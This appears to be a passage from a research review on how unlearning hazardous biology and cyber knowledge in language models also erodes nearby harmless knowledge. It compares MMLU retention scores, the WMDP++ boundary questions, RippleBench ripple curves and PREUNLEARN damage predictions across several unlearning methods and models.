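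Suppose the scoring formula uses both measures as plain accuracies. With Zephyr's starting scores, reducing virology to guesswork lowers MMLU by 0.32 points, which is equivalent to about four of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. An unlearning method that destroyed all of the model's virology would therefore outrank one that preserved it if it also made the model fail five more of the hazardous questions. A harsher method could well do both, because virology and hazardous biology are closely related.

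The overall score can hold steady while virology accuracy collapses, even if nobody intends it, because the 166 virology questions carry a weight of only 1.2% in one half of the score, while the other half rewards removing closely related material. Adding virology accuracy to the formula as a separate term would change the ranking and take almost no extra work, since the model has already answered those questions as part of MMLU.

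Li, Wang and colleagues also chose their settings with a combined score, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is an average that gives more weight to low values. They list search grids with 25 combinations of settings for each of their own two methods, 12 for NPO and 7 for gradient difference. A wider search has more chances of finding a good result, so part of the new methods' advantage may come from the extra tries.

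The general score also varies by chance. When Batorski and Swoboda repeated their search five times on TOFU, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.65, with an average of 0.63. Their main results table gives 0.65, the top of that range. The gap between 0.65 and the average is small compared with their lead over most of the older methods. It matters more for the comparison with the original model, which scored 0.62, because most of the apparent improvement from unlearning disappears when the average is used.

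### How the choice of test can flatter the score

Scores for individual subjects can also hide damage if the subjects are too far from the removed material. If Li and colleagues had reported only college biology and college computer science, Zephyr would have looked almost unharmed by RMU. Most of what those two subjects test is apparently not close to the removed material, despite their names. Subjects such as history or geography would be an even weaker check.

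TOFU shows this more clearly because it has tests at three distances from the target. The closest covers invented authors whom the model should still know, the next covers real authors, and the furthest covers general world facts. Its general score is the harmonic mean of nine measures, three from each test. Batorski and Swoboda report all nine for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After NPO had removed 5% of the invented authors, the probability that the model assigned to correct answers about the remaining ones fell from 0.99 to 0.51, and the overlap between its written answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The general score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, partly because some of the other measures rose. The size of the loss is a poor guide to losses in virology because these authors are invented, but the result shows that a different benchmark with a different kind of average can also hide a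 large loss close to the target.

#### Testing what the training protected

A retention score also looks better when the test resembles the retain set. TOFU is an extreme case because the training examples used to preserve knowledge and some of the test questions cover the same retained authors. The formula that Batorski and Swoboda found for TOFU directly rewards the model for raising the probability of the retain-set answers, which they note helps the parts of the general score based on those probabilities. A high score then shows that the model kept what it was trained to retain, but it is weaker evidence that the model kept harmless facts missing from the retain set.

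The retain set and the test also overlap in work on hazardous knowledge, though more loosely. Pan and Wang used Wikidata, a public database of facts, as their retain set because it covers general subjects. MMLU also covers general subjects. Neither contains much of the biology closest to the forget set, so a method can do well on both without anyone having protected or checked virology. A fairer test would use neighbouring topics that the retain set doesn't contain.

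#### Testing one question at a time

Most MMLU scores come from asking each question on its own, which isn't how people use a chatbot. Pan and Wang also measured MMLU after a short conversation. The model first answered five other questions, and after each one a program told it whether it was right and, if not, gave it the correct answer. Then came the MMLU question. These are the overall MMLU scores, in percent:

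| Model | Question alone | After five WMDP biology questions | After five sociology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 57.4 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 55.2 | 23.0 | 60.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 54.3 | 25.3 | 55.4 |

When hazardous biology had come up earlier in the conversation, both RMU models did no better than guessing on the whole of MMLU, including history and law, while the original models lost nothing. On the usual test, without that earlier material, RMU looks almost harmless. The Llama version scored exactly 22.95% whether or not the earlier questions had answer options, which suggests that it gave the same letter nearly every time.

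This loss is much larger than any in the subject scores, and the ordinary retention score doesn't capture it at all. Its practical importance is less clear, because the earlier questions came from WMDP itself. The result doesn't show how the model would perform after a student asked about influenza vaccines. If ordinary virology questions had even part of the same effect, the model would give the student worse answers to later questions on any subject.

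### What overall MMLU is good for

Overall MMLU is still a useful test. Its questions are ready-made and have fixed answers, so a program can mark them without anyone paying experts or arguing about what counts as a good reply. It also covers enough subjects to show when an unlearning method has ruined the model.

In Pan and Wang's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 67% to 25% with gradient ascent, 25% with NPO and 27% with RMU. The three methods are about equally good if judged only by forgetting, but gradient ascent left the model at 25% on MMLU and NPO left it at 28%, compared with 55% for RMU. The first two models lost nearly everything else along with the hazardous biology. Adding Wikidata as a retain set barely helped, with the best of those versions reaching only 30%.

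*ICCU* found the same pattern in a larger model. Qwen3-14B fell from 75% on MMLU to 24% after gradient ascent and 25% after NPO. In Batorski and Swoboda's comparison, gradient difference lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65% to 26%. These overall scores are low enough to reject the models without checking virology separately.

A large fall in overall MMLU shows that the damage is broad, but a small fall only rules out general collapse. The model may still have lost none, some or all of its knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

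MMLU's other advantage is that nearly everyone uses it, but raw scores are comparable only within a paper, because testing set-ups differ between papers. Before any unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 57.4% in Pan and Wang's tests, 60.6% in *ICCU* and 65% in Batorski and Swoboda's. The gap between the lowest and highest is more than ten times what Zephyr would lose from its overall score by forgetting all its virology and computer security. A reader can reasonably compare how far each method lowers the score from its own starting point, but can't tell from final scores of 55% in one paper and 57% in another which method did less harm.

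### What to look for in a retention table

The first separate scores to look for are virology, if the method removed biology knowledge, and computer security, if it removed cyber knowledge. Anyone who has run MMLU already has these scores. College biology and college computer science scores are useful additions but poor substitutes.

If the paper gives only the overall score, a short calculation shows how much it could conceal. When the overall score falls by *D* points and no other subject improves, a subject with weight *w* can have lost up to

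$$\frac{D}{w} \text{ points.}$$

A loss of about 25 points in virology would have lowered the overall MMLU score by only 0.3 points, but it would have taken Zephyr nearly down to guessing in that subject. If other subjects had improved, the overall score might not have fallen at all. An MMLU drop of less than one point is therefore evidence that the model still works, but it doesn't show how much virology the model has lost.

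Subject scores are easier to compare as above-chance accuracy, because a small drop from a low starting score may be a total loss.

Retention scores also have to be read alongside forgetting scores, because the easiest way to keep harmless knowledge is to remove less of everything. Batorski and Swoboda tried two of their formulas on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One left the model scoring 25% on WMDP biology and 53% on MMLU, and the other left it at 33% and 62%. The second formula preserved more general knowledge but also more hazardous knowledge, so the two MMLU scores aren't a fair comparison of side effects.

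Batorski and Swoboda used the WMDP biology questions as the forget set, whereas Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of training. Learning to fail particular questions can change the rest of a model's knowledge less than forgetting a whole field would. A model trained on the test questions may therefore have a high retention score for the amount it appears to have forgotten.

Researchers should report which scores they used to choose their settings. If they tuned on overall MMLU, the final MMLU score partly reflects that choice, and a subject they didn't tune on is better evidence. They should also name the retain set, so readers can see whether the test covers anything the training didn't protect. If every score is multiple choice, the results don't show whether the model can still write a useful answer.

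Even when researchers report a separate score for each closely related subject, MMLU has too few virology and computer security questions to show that a gentler unlearning method has left those subjects intact. To rule out moderate losses, they need many more questions close to the removed material, with checked answers.

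## How do unlearned models do on harmless expert questions close to the hazardous ones?

Diamant and colleagues added 200 boundary questions to WMDP, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, and called the extended benchmark WMDP++. In their clearest case, unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's correct answers on the harmless biology questions from 98 to 47, while its MMLU score fell by only one point.

### Writing the boundary questions

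GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote nearly all of the questions, with four for each of the 25 categories in a domain. Its instructions were to match the hazardous questions in style and technical depth without giving usable recipes. In biology, that meant asking about mechanisms, molecular structure, evolutionary history and the principles of diagnosis. In cybersecurity, it meant asking about the theory behind vulnerabilities, weak points in protocols and the logic of detecting attacks.

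Three language models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-5.2 itself) then judged whether each answer was correct, whether the question needed professional knowledge and whether it could help an attacker. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions. Diamant and colleagues report that the judges agreed, but don't say how many questions anyone disputed or rejected.

### Zephyr-7B after RMU

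For this test, Diamant and colleagues downloaded the RMU version of Zephyr that the Center for AI Safety had released. These are its biology results, in percent:

| Test | Questions | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 65.9 | 31.7 | 84 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 3 |
| High school and college biology (MMLU) | 454 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 6 |
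| Boundary questions | 100 | 98.0 | 47.0 | 70 |

The overall score barely moved because it averages over 57 subjects, but the biology scores didn't show the loss either. The model answered 13 fewer of the 454 high school and college biology questions correctly, a drop small enough to be due to chance, but it lost more than half of its correct answers on the boundary questions.

Diamant and colleagues conclude that MMLU is too coarse to detect this damage even when narrowed to the relevant subjects. That holds for the two subjects they combined, but they left out virology, where Li and colleagues had already found a collapse in performance. The boundary questions are still important evidence, because unlearned models also do much worse on them, and they probably don't have the virology test's many wrong answer keys.

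The cybersecurity results are similar. The same model's score fell from 96% to 46% on the boundary questions, but only from 56.5% to 52.0% on the related MMLU subjects. Those subjects are probably high school and college computer science, which would leave out computer security, the subject closest to cybersecurity.

### Five methods on two models

The study covers RMU, ELM, NPO and two newer methods, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting update to conflict as little as possible with what the model needs for a small retain set. The next two tables give accuracy in percent, and "related subjects" refers to the narrower MMLU scores.

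**Biology**

| Model and method | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | Related subjects | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
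| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

**Cybersecurity**

| Model and method | WMDP cyber | All of MMLU | Related subjects | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
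| Llama-3-8B, original | 44.4 | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.6 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 30.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 36.2 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 27.6 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.6 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 41.8 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 96 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.4 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 46 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.3 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35 |
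| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 32.5 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 56 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 34.0 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 25.0 | 44.1 | 29.5 | 30 |

#### One unlearned model or two?

The tables' 20 rows for unlearned models almost certainly describe only 13 different models. For ELM, NPO and SimNPO, and for RMU on Zephyr, the MMLU scores in the two domains match to four decimal places, so a single model probably supplied both sets of results in each case. The Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, the released model's page, confirms that the model had both biology and cyber knowledge removed. The scores differ for RMU on Llama and for OrthoGrad on both models, which suggests that these were trained separately for each domain.

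OPTML-Group, which released the NPO version of Zephyr, says in *NPO-Unlearned Model on Task "WMDP"* that the unlearning covered only biology. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe the forget set as biosecurity texts and the retain set as Wikitext. The model still lost 40 points on harmless cybersecurity questions. It also lost about half of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU as a whole, so the cybersecurity loss looks like broad damage rather than a specific link between virology and computing.

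#### How much of the damage was hidden?

Only one of the 13 models, Zephyr with RMU, kept its MMLU score nearly intact. Four lost about 6 points, and the other eight lost more than 11, which was enough to show serious problems without the boundary questions. The Llama model that had cyber knowledge removed with RMU scored 23% on all of MMLU, slightly worse than guessing, so we can't tell from its 25% on the boundary questions whether it lost nearby knowledge in particular.

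ELM on Llama comes closest to a second case where MMLU and related-subject scores show little of the damage. It lost 6 points on MMLU and 4 on the related computing subjects, but 59 on the cybersecurity boundary questions.

The downloaded models already had some of the broad damage. OPTML-Group's *SimNPO-Unlearned Model on Task "WMDP"* gives an MMLU score of 47.1% for its version of Zephyr, down from 58.5%. Fan and colleagues report 44% for the NPO version.

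Diamant and colleagues trained the Llama versions themselves, except for ELM. They looked for settings that lowered the hazardous score sharply with little loss on MMLU, but RMU still did badly. Part of the reason may be that they set α, which they call intervention strength, to 5. In Li and colleagues' formula, α is the weight of the retain-set term, and Fan and colleagues searched values from 800 to 1,600 for the corresponding weight on Zephyr. If this is the same setting, the retain set did very little to protect Llama.

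Llama-3-8B may also be a difficult model for RMU. Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU lowered its MMLU score to 40.1% while leaving its WMDP biology score at 49.4%. In their tests, the Instruct version, which is further trained to follow instructions, still scored 56.5% on MMLU after RMU. Pan and Wang also got a much better result from the Instruct version. RMU's results on Llama in WMDP++ are therefore a poor guide to what the method can do.

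The ELM results conflict with the method's original evaluation. Gandikota and colleagues reported 56.6% on MMLU for Zephyr after ELM and only slight losses in closely related subjects. Diamant and colleagues used weights released by the same group but measured 52.8% on MMLU and a fall from 72.0% to 46.3% in high school and college biology. Different test software or a different version of the weights could explain this, but neither paper establishes the cause.

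### Comparing methods that forget equally much

SimNPO on Zephyr has the best biology boundary score of any unlearned model, at 67%. But it still answers 45.6% of the hazardous questions correctly, far more than the others, so it did well mostly because it removed less knowledge.

To allow for such differences, the next table gives the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that each model lost on each kind of question, calculated from the scores above.

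| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | Hazardous cyber | Harmless cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 100 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 81 | 69 | 74 | 82 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 90 | 85 | 42 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 98 | 95 | 87 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 95 | 83 | 86 | 56 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 84 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 96 | 96 | 74 | 86 |
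| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 99 | 99 | 55 | 56 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 50 | 42 | 46 | 48 |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 86 | 85 | 100 | 93 |

In biology, the loss on harmless questions is within 14 percentage points of the loss on hazardous ones in every row, so none of the five methods did much to separate the two kinds of question. Models that lost more hazardous biology also lost more harmless expert biology.

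Methods that leave a model with similar scores on hazardous biology can differ much more in how far they damage its other knowledge. Zephyr scored 31.7% on hazardous biology after RMU and 30.7% after OrthoGrad, but its MMLU score was 5 points higher with RMU. It also scored 11 points higher with RMU on the boundary questions, though with 100 questions that gap could be due to chance. ELM and NPO both brought Zephyr close to guessing on hazardous biology and on the boundary questions, but its MMLU score was 10 points higher with ELM.

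Cybersecurity has one clear exception to the pattern. SimNPO and OrthoGrad both left Llama at 27.6% on the hazardous questions, but on the harmless ones it scored 57% after OrthoGrad and only 35% after SimNPO. That difference is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The OrthoGrad result is odd, though, because the same model had fallen to 29% on the related computing subjects. The model may have kept some security knowledge, or the harmless questions may have been easier.

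The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In biology, RMU had one of the better boundary scores on Zephyr and the worst on Llama, and two models are too few for a general ranking. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which presents a way to diagnose what an unlearning run did to a model, treats its WMDP classifications as descriptions of particular runs and advises repeating the tests whenever the model changes. ELM's poor results on Zephyr also fit badly with the ripple curves, where Rinberg and colleagues found that its accuracy recovers smoothly with distance.

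### How reliable are 100 questions?

One hundred questions are enough to detect losses this large. The drop from 98% to 47% is 51 points, and a drop of about 10 would be statistically significant. Even the smallest drop in either domain, 20 points for NPO on Llama in cybersecurity, is significant.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but they come in groups of four on the same topic. If a model tended to get all four right or all four wrong, the test would be more like one with 25 questions, and a drop from 98% would have to be about 20 points to be significant. Zephyr lost far more than that after RMU. Small differences between methods are harder to establish, because two scores near 50% have to differ by about 14 points to be significant even if all 100 questions are independent.

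A larger set would help with those comparisons. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ConceptGuard, which pairs each of 2,595 hazardous questions with a harmless counterpart from the same domain. The paper sets aside 519 pairs for testing and uses the rest for training.

#### Are they really expert questions?

The original Llama answered all 100 biology questions correctly, and Zephyr answered 98. These scores are surprisingly high, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to write the questions at PhD level and the same models scored only 72% to 75% in high school and college biology. The new questions are probably easier than intended, or their wrong options are too easy to rule out.

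This makes the boundary scores less sensitive to mild damage, because a model that starts out giving the correct answer a high probability can lose much of that probability and still pick the right letter. The large losses are very unlikely to be artifacts of the test.

The high scores make it less likely that many of the machine-written questions have wrong answer keys, because two different models agreed with nearly all of the keys. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the science is correct, because language models can share the same mistakes.

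#### The unchecked biology set

Some of the biology questions may require knowledge that Li and colleagues meant to remove. Agreement on the answers doesn't show that the questions are safe.

A great many of the questions would have to be hazardous to explain the main result. Suppose 25 of the 100 were, and Zephyr failed all of them after RMU. It would then have answered 47 of the other 75 correctly, or 63%, while the original model missed at most two of those 75. Zephyr also lost about as much accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which humans had checked, so mislabeled questions are less likely to explain the result.

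### When a harmless question follows another

Diamant and colleagues also tested the models on biology boundary questions with other boundary questions and their answers earlier in the prompt. The original Zephyr scored 99%. The RMU version scored 25%, compared with 47% when given each question alone. The NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of both models also scored exactly 25%, which suggests that they gave the same letter every time. The ELM versions did not collapse this way.

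Pan and Wang had found a similar collapse after hazardous questions. Ordinary biology questions can evidently trigger it too, for these models and this question format.

Text related to the hazardous topics can disrupt a model's answers even to questions from unrelated subjects. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that a model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a WMDP example came before each question. In one of their examples, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a short introduction containing terms such as "biosecurity".

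## How far from the target does the damage reach?

Boundary questions measure the damage only right beside the hazardous material. To find out where it ends, two teams asked about subjects further and further away. Both found that the loss shrinks with distance, but with the harsher methods some remains even on subjects unrelated to the target.

### Putting Wikipedia in order of distance

Rinberg and colleagues built their test, RippleBench-WMDP-Bio, almost entirely by machine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 identified the topic of each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, giving 584 topics in total. For each topic, a search system listed the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles closest in meaning. Claude then extracted the main facts from every article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961 different questions on about 70,700 topics.

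The search system turns each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by cosine similarity, which compares the lists directly, and by rank, which is an article's place in the search results, with the closest article at rank 1. Rank is easier to picture, but the distance a given rank represents depends on how much Wikipedia has on the subject. Influenza has so many related articles that the 400th may still be close, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be off the subject.

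Their example for influenza B virus shows what the ranks mean in practice:

| Rank | How close | Articles found there |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Core | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Near or dual-use | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Adjacent | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Same sub-domain | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | General biomedical context | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
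| 500 and above | Unrelated | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

A ripple curve plots the average loss of accuracy at each distance from the target. For example, if the original model answered four of the five rhinovirus questions correctly and the unlearned model answered three, that topic's loss of 20 percentage points would be included in the average for its distance.

Each rank has about 2,600 to 2,750 questions, so a drop of about 2.5 points would be statistically significant even at a single rank. If models tend to get the five questions on an article all right or all wrong, the drop would have to be nearer 6 points. With only 100 boundary questions, it would have to be larger still.

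The curves probably exaggerate how far the damage spreads from any one topic. An article can be close to one target and far from another, and each question appears at nearly eight distances on average, but the unlearning removes the whole domain at once. Suppose an article is at rank 3 for ricin and rank 300 for anthrax. If the model forgets it because it is about ricin, the loss also counts at rank 300. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each article only at its smallest distance but kept the simpler rule.

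### What the eight curves look like

For the main experiment, Rinberg and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another group had released. The original model's accuracy stays high at every distance from the target. Every unlearned version does clearly worse close to it, and nearly all recover further out.

The most damage came from gradient difference and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore what it lost. Close to the target, both methods left accuracy more than 25% below the original model's, and the loss stayed large at all distances. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance.

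Three methods caused smaller losses near the target. Representation Rerouting (RR) turns the activations for hazardous text towards unrelated directions, and PullBack & proJect (PB&J) removes the directions linked to the target from the model's activations. Both left accuracy on distant topics close to its original level. The third method is RMU with adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during unlearning to make the result harder to undo. The remaining two of the eight methods are ordinary RMU and Representation Noising, which makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

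A mild damage curve may reflect weak unlearning rather than precision. In an earlier version of the study, Rinberg and colleagues found no clear winner, because the methods that lowered WMDP scores further generally did more damage to knowledge distant from the target. SimNPO's good boundary score on Zephyr also reflected weaker unlearning.

A loss at rank 500 or beyond is hard to attribute to spillover from virology, since the articles there are unrelated to it. It looks like general damage to the model. That is puzzling, because general damage should lower MMLU scores, and Rinberg and colleagues note that earlier tests of the same methods found very little loss on MMLU. Overlap between neighbourhoods may explain part of the discrepancy, since some articles far from one target are close to another.

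The two versions of the study also differ on how forgetting relates to distance from the target. The earlier version, with 49,247 different questions, reported that forgetting was more closely related to whether a question covered a WMDP topic than to its distance. The later version, with seven times as many questions, reports that forgetting declines gradually with distance. Both descriptions can be right if accuracy jumps sharply between the WMDP questions and their nearest neighbours and then climbs slowly, and the later version does report such a jump.

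### Is the curve the same for every model?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The accuracy-loss curves were nearly identical to Llama's, which suggests that the ripple depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. If so, a developer could use a small model to find out a method's side effects before applying it to a large one.

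The evidence for this is narrower than it sounds. ELM accounts for most of it, since that is the only method they list for all four models. They list RMU runs for Llama and Zephyr only, and they tested the other six methods on Llama alone. (Rohit Gandikota, who led the development of ELM, is also an author of RippleBench.)

On the boundary questions in Diamant and colleagues' tests, however, ELM damaged harmless biology more on Zephyr than on Llama, and RMU did the reverse, though differences in settings probably explain part of this. Knowing only which method was used is therefore not enough to predict the damage. A more modest claim, that the same method with the same settings may well give similar curves on different models, fits both studies better.

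### How the damage changes during unlearning

The released models include eight checkpoints for each method, saved at successive stages of unlearning. With RMU, accuracy falls steadily. With ELM, accuracy near the target drops sharply at first and then partly recovers. Gradient difference also causes a steep early drop followed by a partial recovery.

Stopping ELM early could thus produce a worse model than letting it finish, while stopping RMU early would spare harmless knowledge but remove less of the hazardous knowledge. A comparison of methods at a single checkpoint therefore depends partly on when each one stopped.

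Rinberg and colleagues also tracked accuracy at ranks 1, 50 and 500. The three sets of curves look much alike, and methods that reduced accuracy more at rank 1 also reduced it more at rank 500. None of the eight methods, at any stage, caused strong forgetting close to the target without some loss far away.

### Checking the questions with people

A language model wrote the questions and a search system set the distances, so Rinberg and colleagues asked 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check both. The workers weren't biologists, so they saw only those WMDP-based questions that Claude had rated easy. They also saw a parallel set on school subjects.

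Workers broadly agreed with the system about distance. When one article was among the ten closest to the topic and the other was far away, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance. A ripple curve is therefore reliable for comparing widely separated ranks, such as 1 to 10 against 250 to 500, but small differences in rank mean little.

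In another experiment, workers answered the questions with and without the extracted facts in front of them. On the WMDP-based set, they got 75.8% right with the facts and 47.6% without, so the facts help to answer the questions, as they should. The gap was about the same at all distances, so the questions don't become easier or worse as the topics get further from the target.

When workers answered without the facts, 26.8% of their responses were "I don't know". About 65% of their other answers were correct, even though the questions were derived from a bioweapons benchmark. Ordinary people with some general knowledge can therefore answer at least the easy questions, which matters for the comparison with boundary questions below.

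### The same pattern with harmless targets

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how far damage spreads when the target is an ordinary Wikipedia subject, so their results concern unlearning in general rather than hazardous knowledge. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by meaning and discarded those that fitted none. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages each from every cluster. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately and tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other nine clusters.

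Their main measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has *T* words or word pieces and the model gives the actual one at position *t* the probability *p<sub>t</sub>*, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Su and colleagues divide the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before. These are the results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

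| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions written from the same passages. (Beside those accuracies, Su and colleagues give slightly lower perplexity figures of 4.97, 3.49 and 2.31.)

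To compare runs that forget by different amounts, they define a damage ratio. For a forget set *f* and a set of test passages *e*,

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the test passages, 1 means as much damage as to the target, and above 1 means more. For the averages in the table, the ratio is ln 3.80 / ln 5.20, or about 0.81, in the same domain. In other domains it is ln 2.42 / ln 5.20, or about 0.54, so by this measure subjects unrelated to the unlearning take more than half as much damage as the target.

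The damage looks less severe when measured by accuracy than by perplexity. Accuracy fell 39% as much in the same domain as on the forget set, and 31% as much in other domains. Perplexity depends on every word of a passage, including phrasing that carries no facts, so it can rise a lot while the model still picks the right answer. The two accuracy drops outside the forget set differ by only 0.7 points, which is too little to show that the same domain suffered more than other domains, though the perplexity results support that order more firmly.

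Gradient ascent is close to a worst case, because it has no retain-set term. Su and colleagues also ran NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten. These two methods raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%, while gradient ascent raised it nearly thirteenfold on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average damage followed the same order in all six combinations of model and method. But a run that barely affects its target isn't a strong test of how far serious forgetting spreads.

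The clusters are also more clearly separated than topics in biology, because Su and colleagues discarded passages that fell between subjects. This removed many of the borderline cases that make hazardous-knowledge unlearning difficult. Virology and dual-use virology, for example, would hardly form two well-separated clusters.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

If distance shapes the damage, it should be possible to estimate it before changing the model. Su and colleagues took 80 measurements of each pair of forget set and test set, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two sets' centres in an embedding space. They then fitted three standard statistical models to predict the damage ratio from these measurements. They tested each predictor on a domain whose unlearning results they had excluded from the fitting.

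Across the six combinations of model and method, the best predictor explained 53% to 87% of the variation in the damage ratio when each domain was left out in turn. On a tenth domain, held out from the start, the best predictor explained 58% to 89%. These figures slightly overstate how well the approach works, because the best of the three predictors was picked after the results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three predictors ranged from explaining 26% of the variation on the tenth domain to explaining 75%.

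The strongest single predictor of damage was the distance between the centres of the two sets, with less damage when they were further apart. For gradient ascent and NPO on Llama, the full set of measurements ranked the risks noticeably better than distance alone. Among the other measurements, longer forget-set passages were associated with more damage.

Su and colleagues suggest using the predictor mainly to rank risks, so that a developer can add retain-set text around the most exposed subjects or choose a different forget set. It is unclear how well the predictor ranks them, because the paper contains two incompatible sets of Spearman correlations (1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation). One set has values of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. The other has values of 0.54 and 0.59 for Llama, under what the paper describes as the same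 procedure. If the lower figures are correct, the predictor could still help developers decide what to test first, but it could not replace the tests.

Nobody has yet shown that it works for hazardous knowledge. Su and colleagues did not test WMDP or RMU, and they expect that methods acting on a model's activations may behave differently.

### Why do boundary questions look so much worse?

Results from RippleBench and the boundary questions conflict on how much models lose right next to the target. Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models scored low on WMDP but much better on the nearest Wikipedia topics. Diamant and colleagues found that losses on hazardous and harmless biology questions were nearly equal.

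Rinberg and colleagues call their gap "the bomb next door". They think current methods suppress the wording of the WMDP questions but leave the underlying concepts largely in place, so dangerous knowledge closely related to those questions survives. The same gap could be good news for someone worried about collateral damage, because some of the surviving knowledge may be harmless. For example, a question about how anthrax bacteria produce their toxin leads to the Wikipedia article on *Bacillus anthracis*, and a question from that article may ask only for basic facts about the bacterium, the kind of knowledge Li and colleagues wanted models to keep.

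The RippleBench paper argues that the gap between the RippleBench and WMDP results isn't an artifact of the benchmark, because crowd workers found the questions equally good at all distances. But that check only compared near and far topics within RippleBench, so its questions may still differ from WMDP's in ways that produce the gap.

Neither team ran the other's questions on its own models, so the explanations that follow are inferences from how the two tests work. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

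#### Encyclopaedia facts and expert questions

The clearest difference between the two tests is the kind of knowledge they cover. RippleBench uses the main facts from encyclopaedia articles, while the boundary questions are meant to match WMDP's technical depth. Li and colleagues' biology forget set consists of research papers. A harmless expert question may resemble those papers more than a Wikipedia fact about anthrax does, even though the fact is closer in topic.

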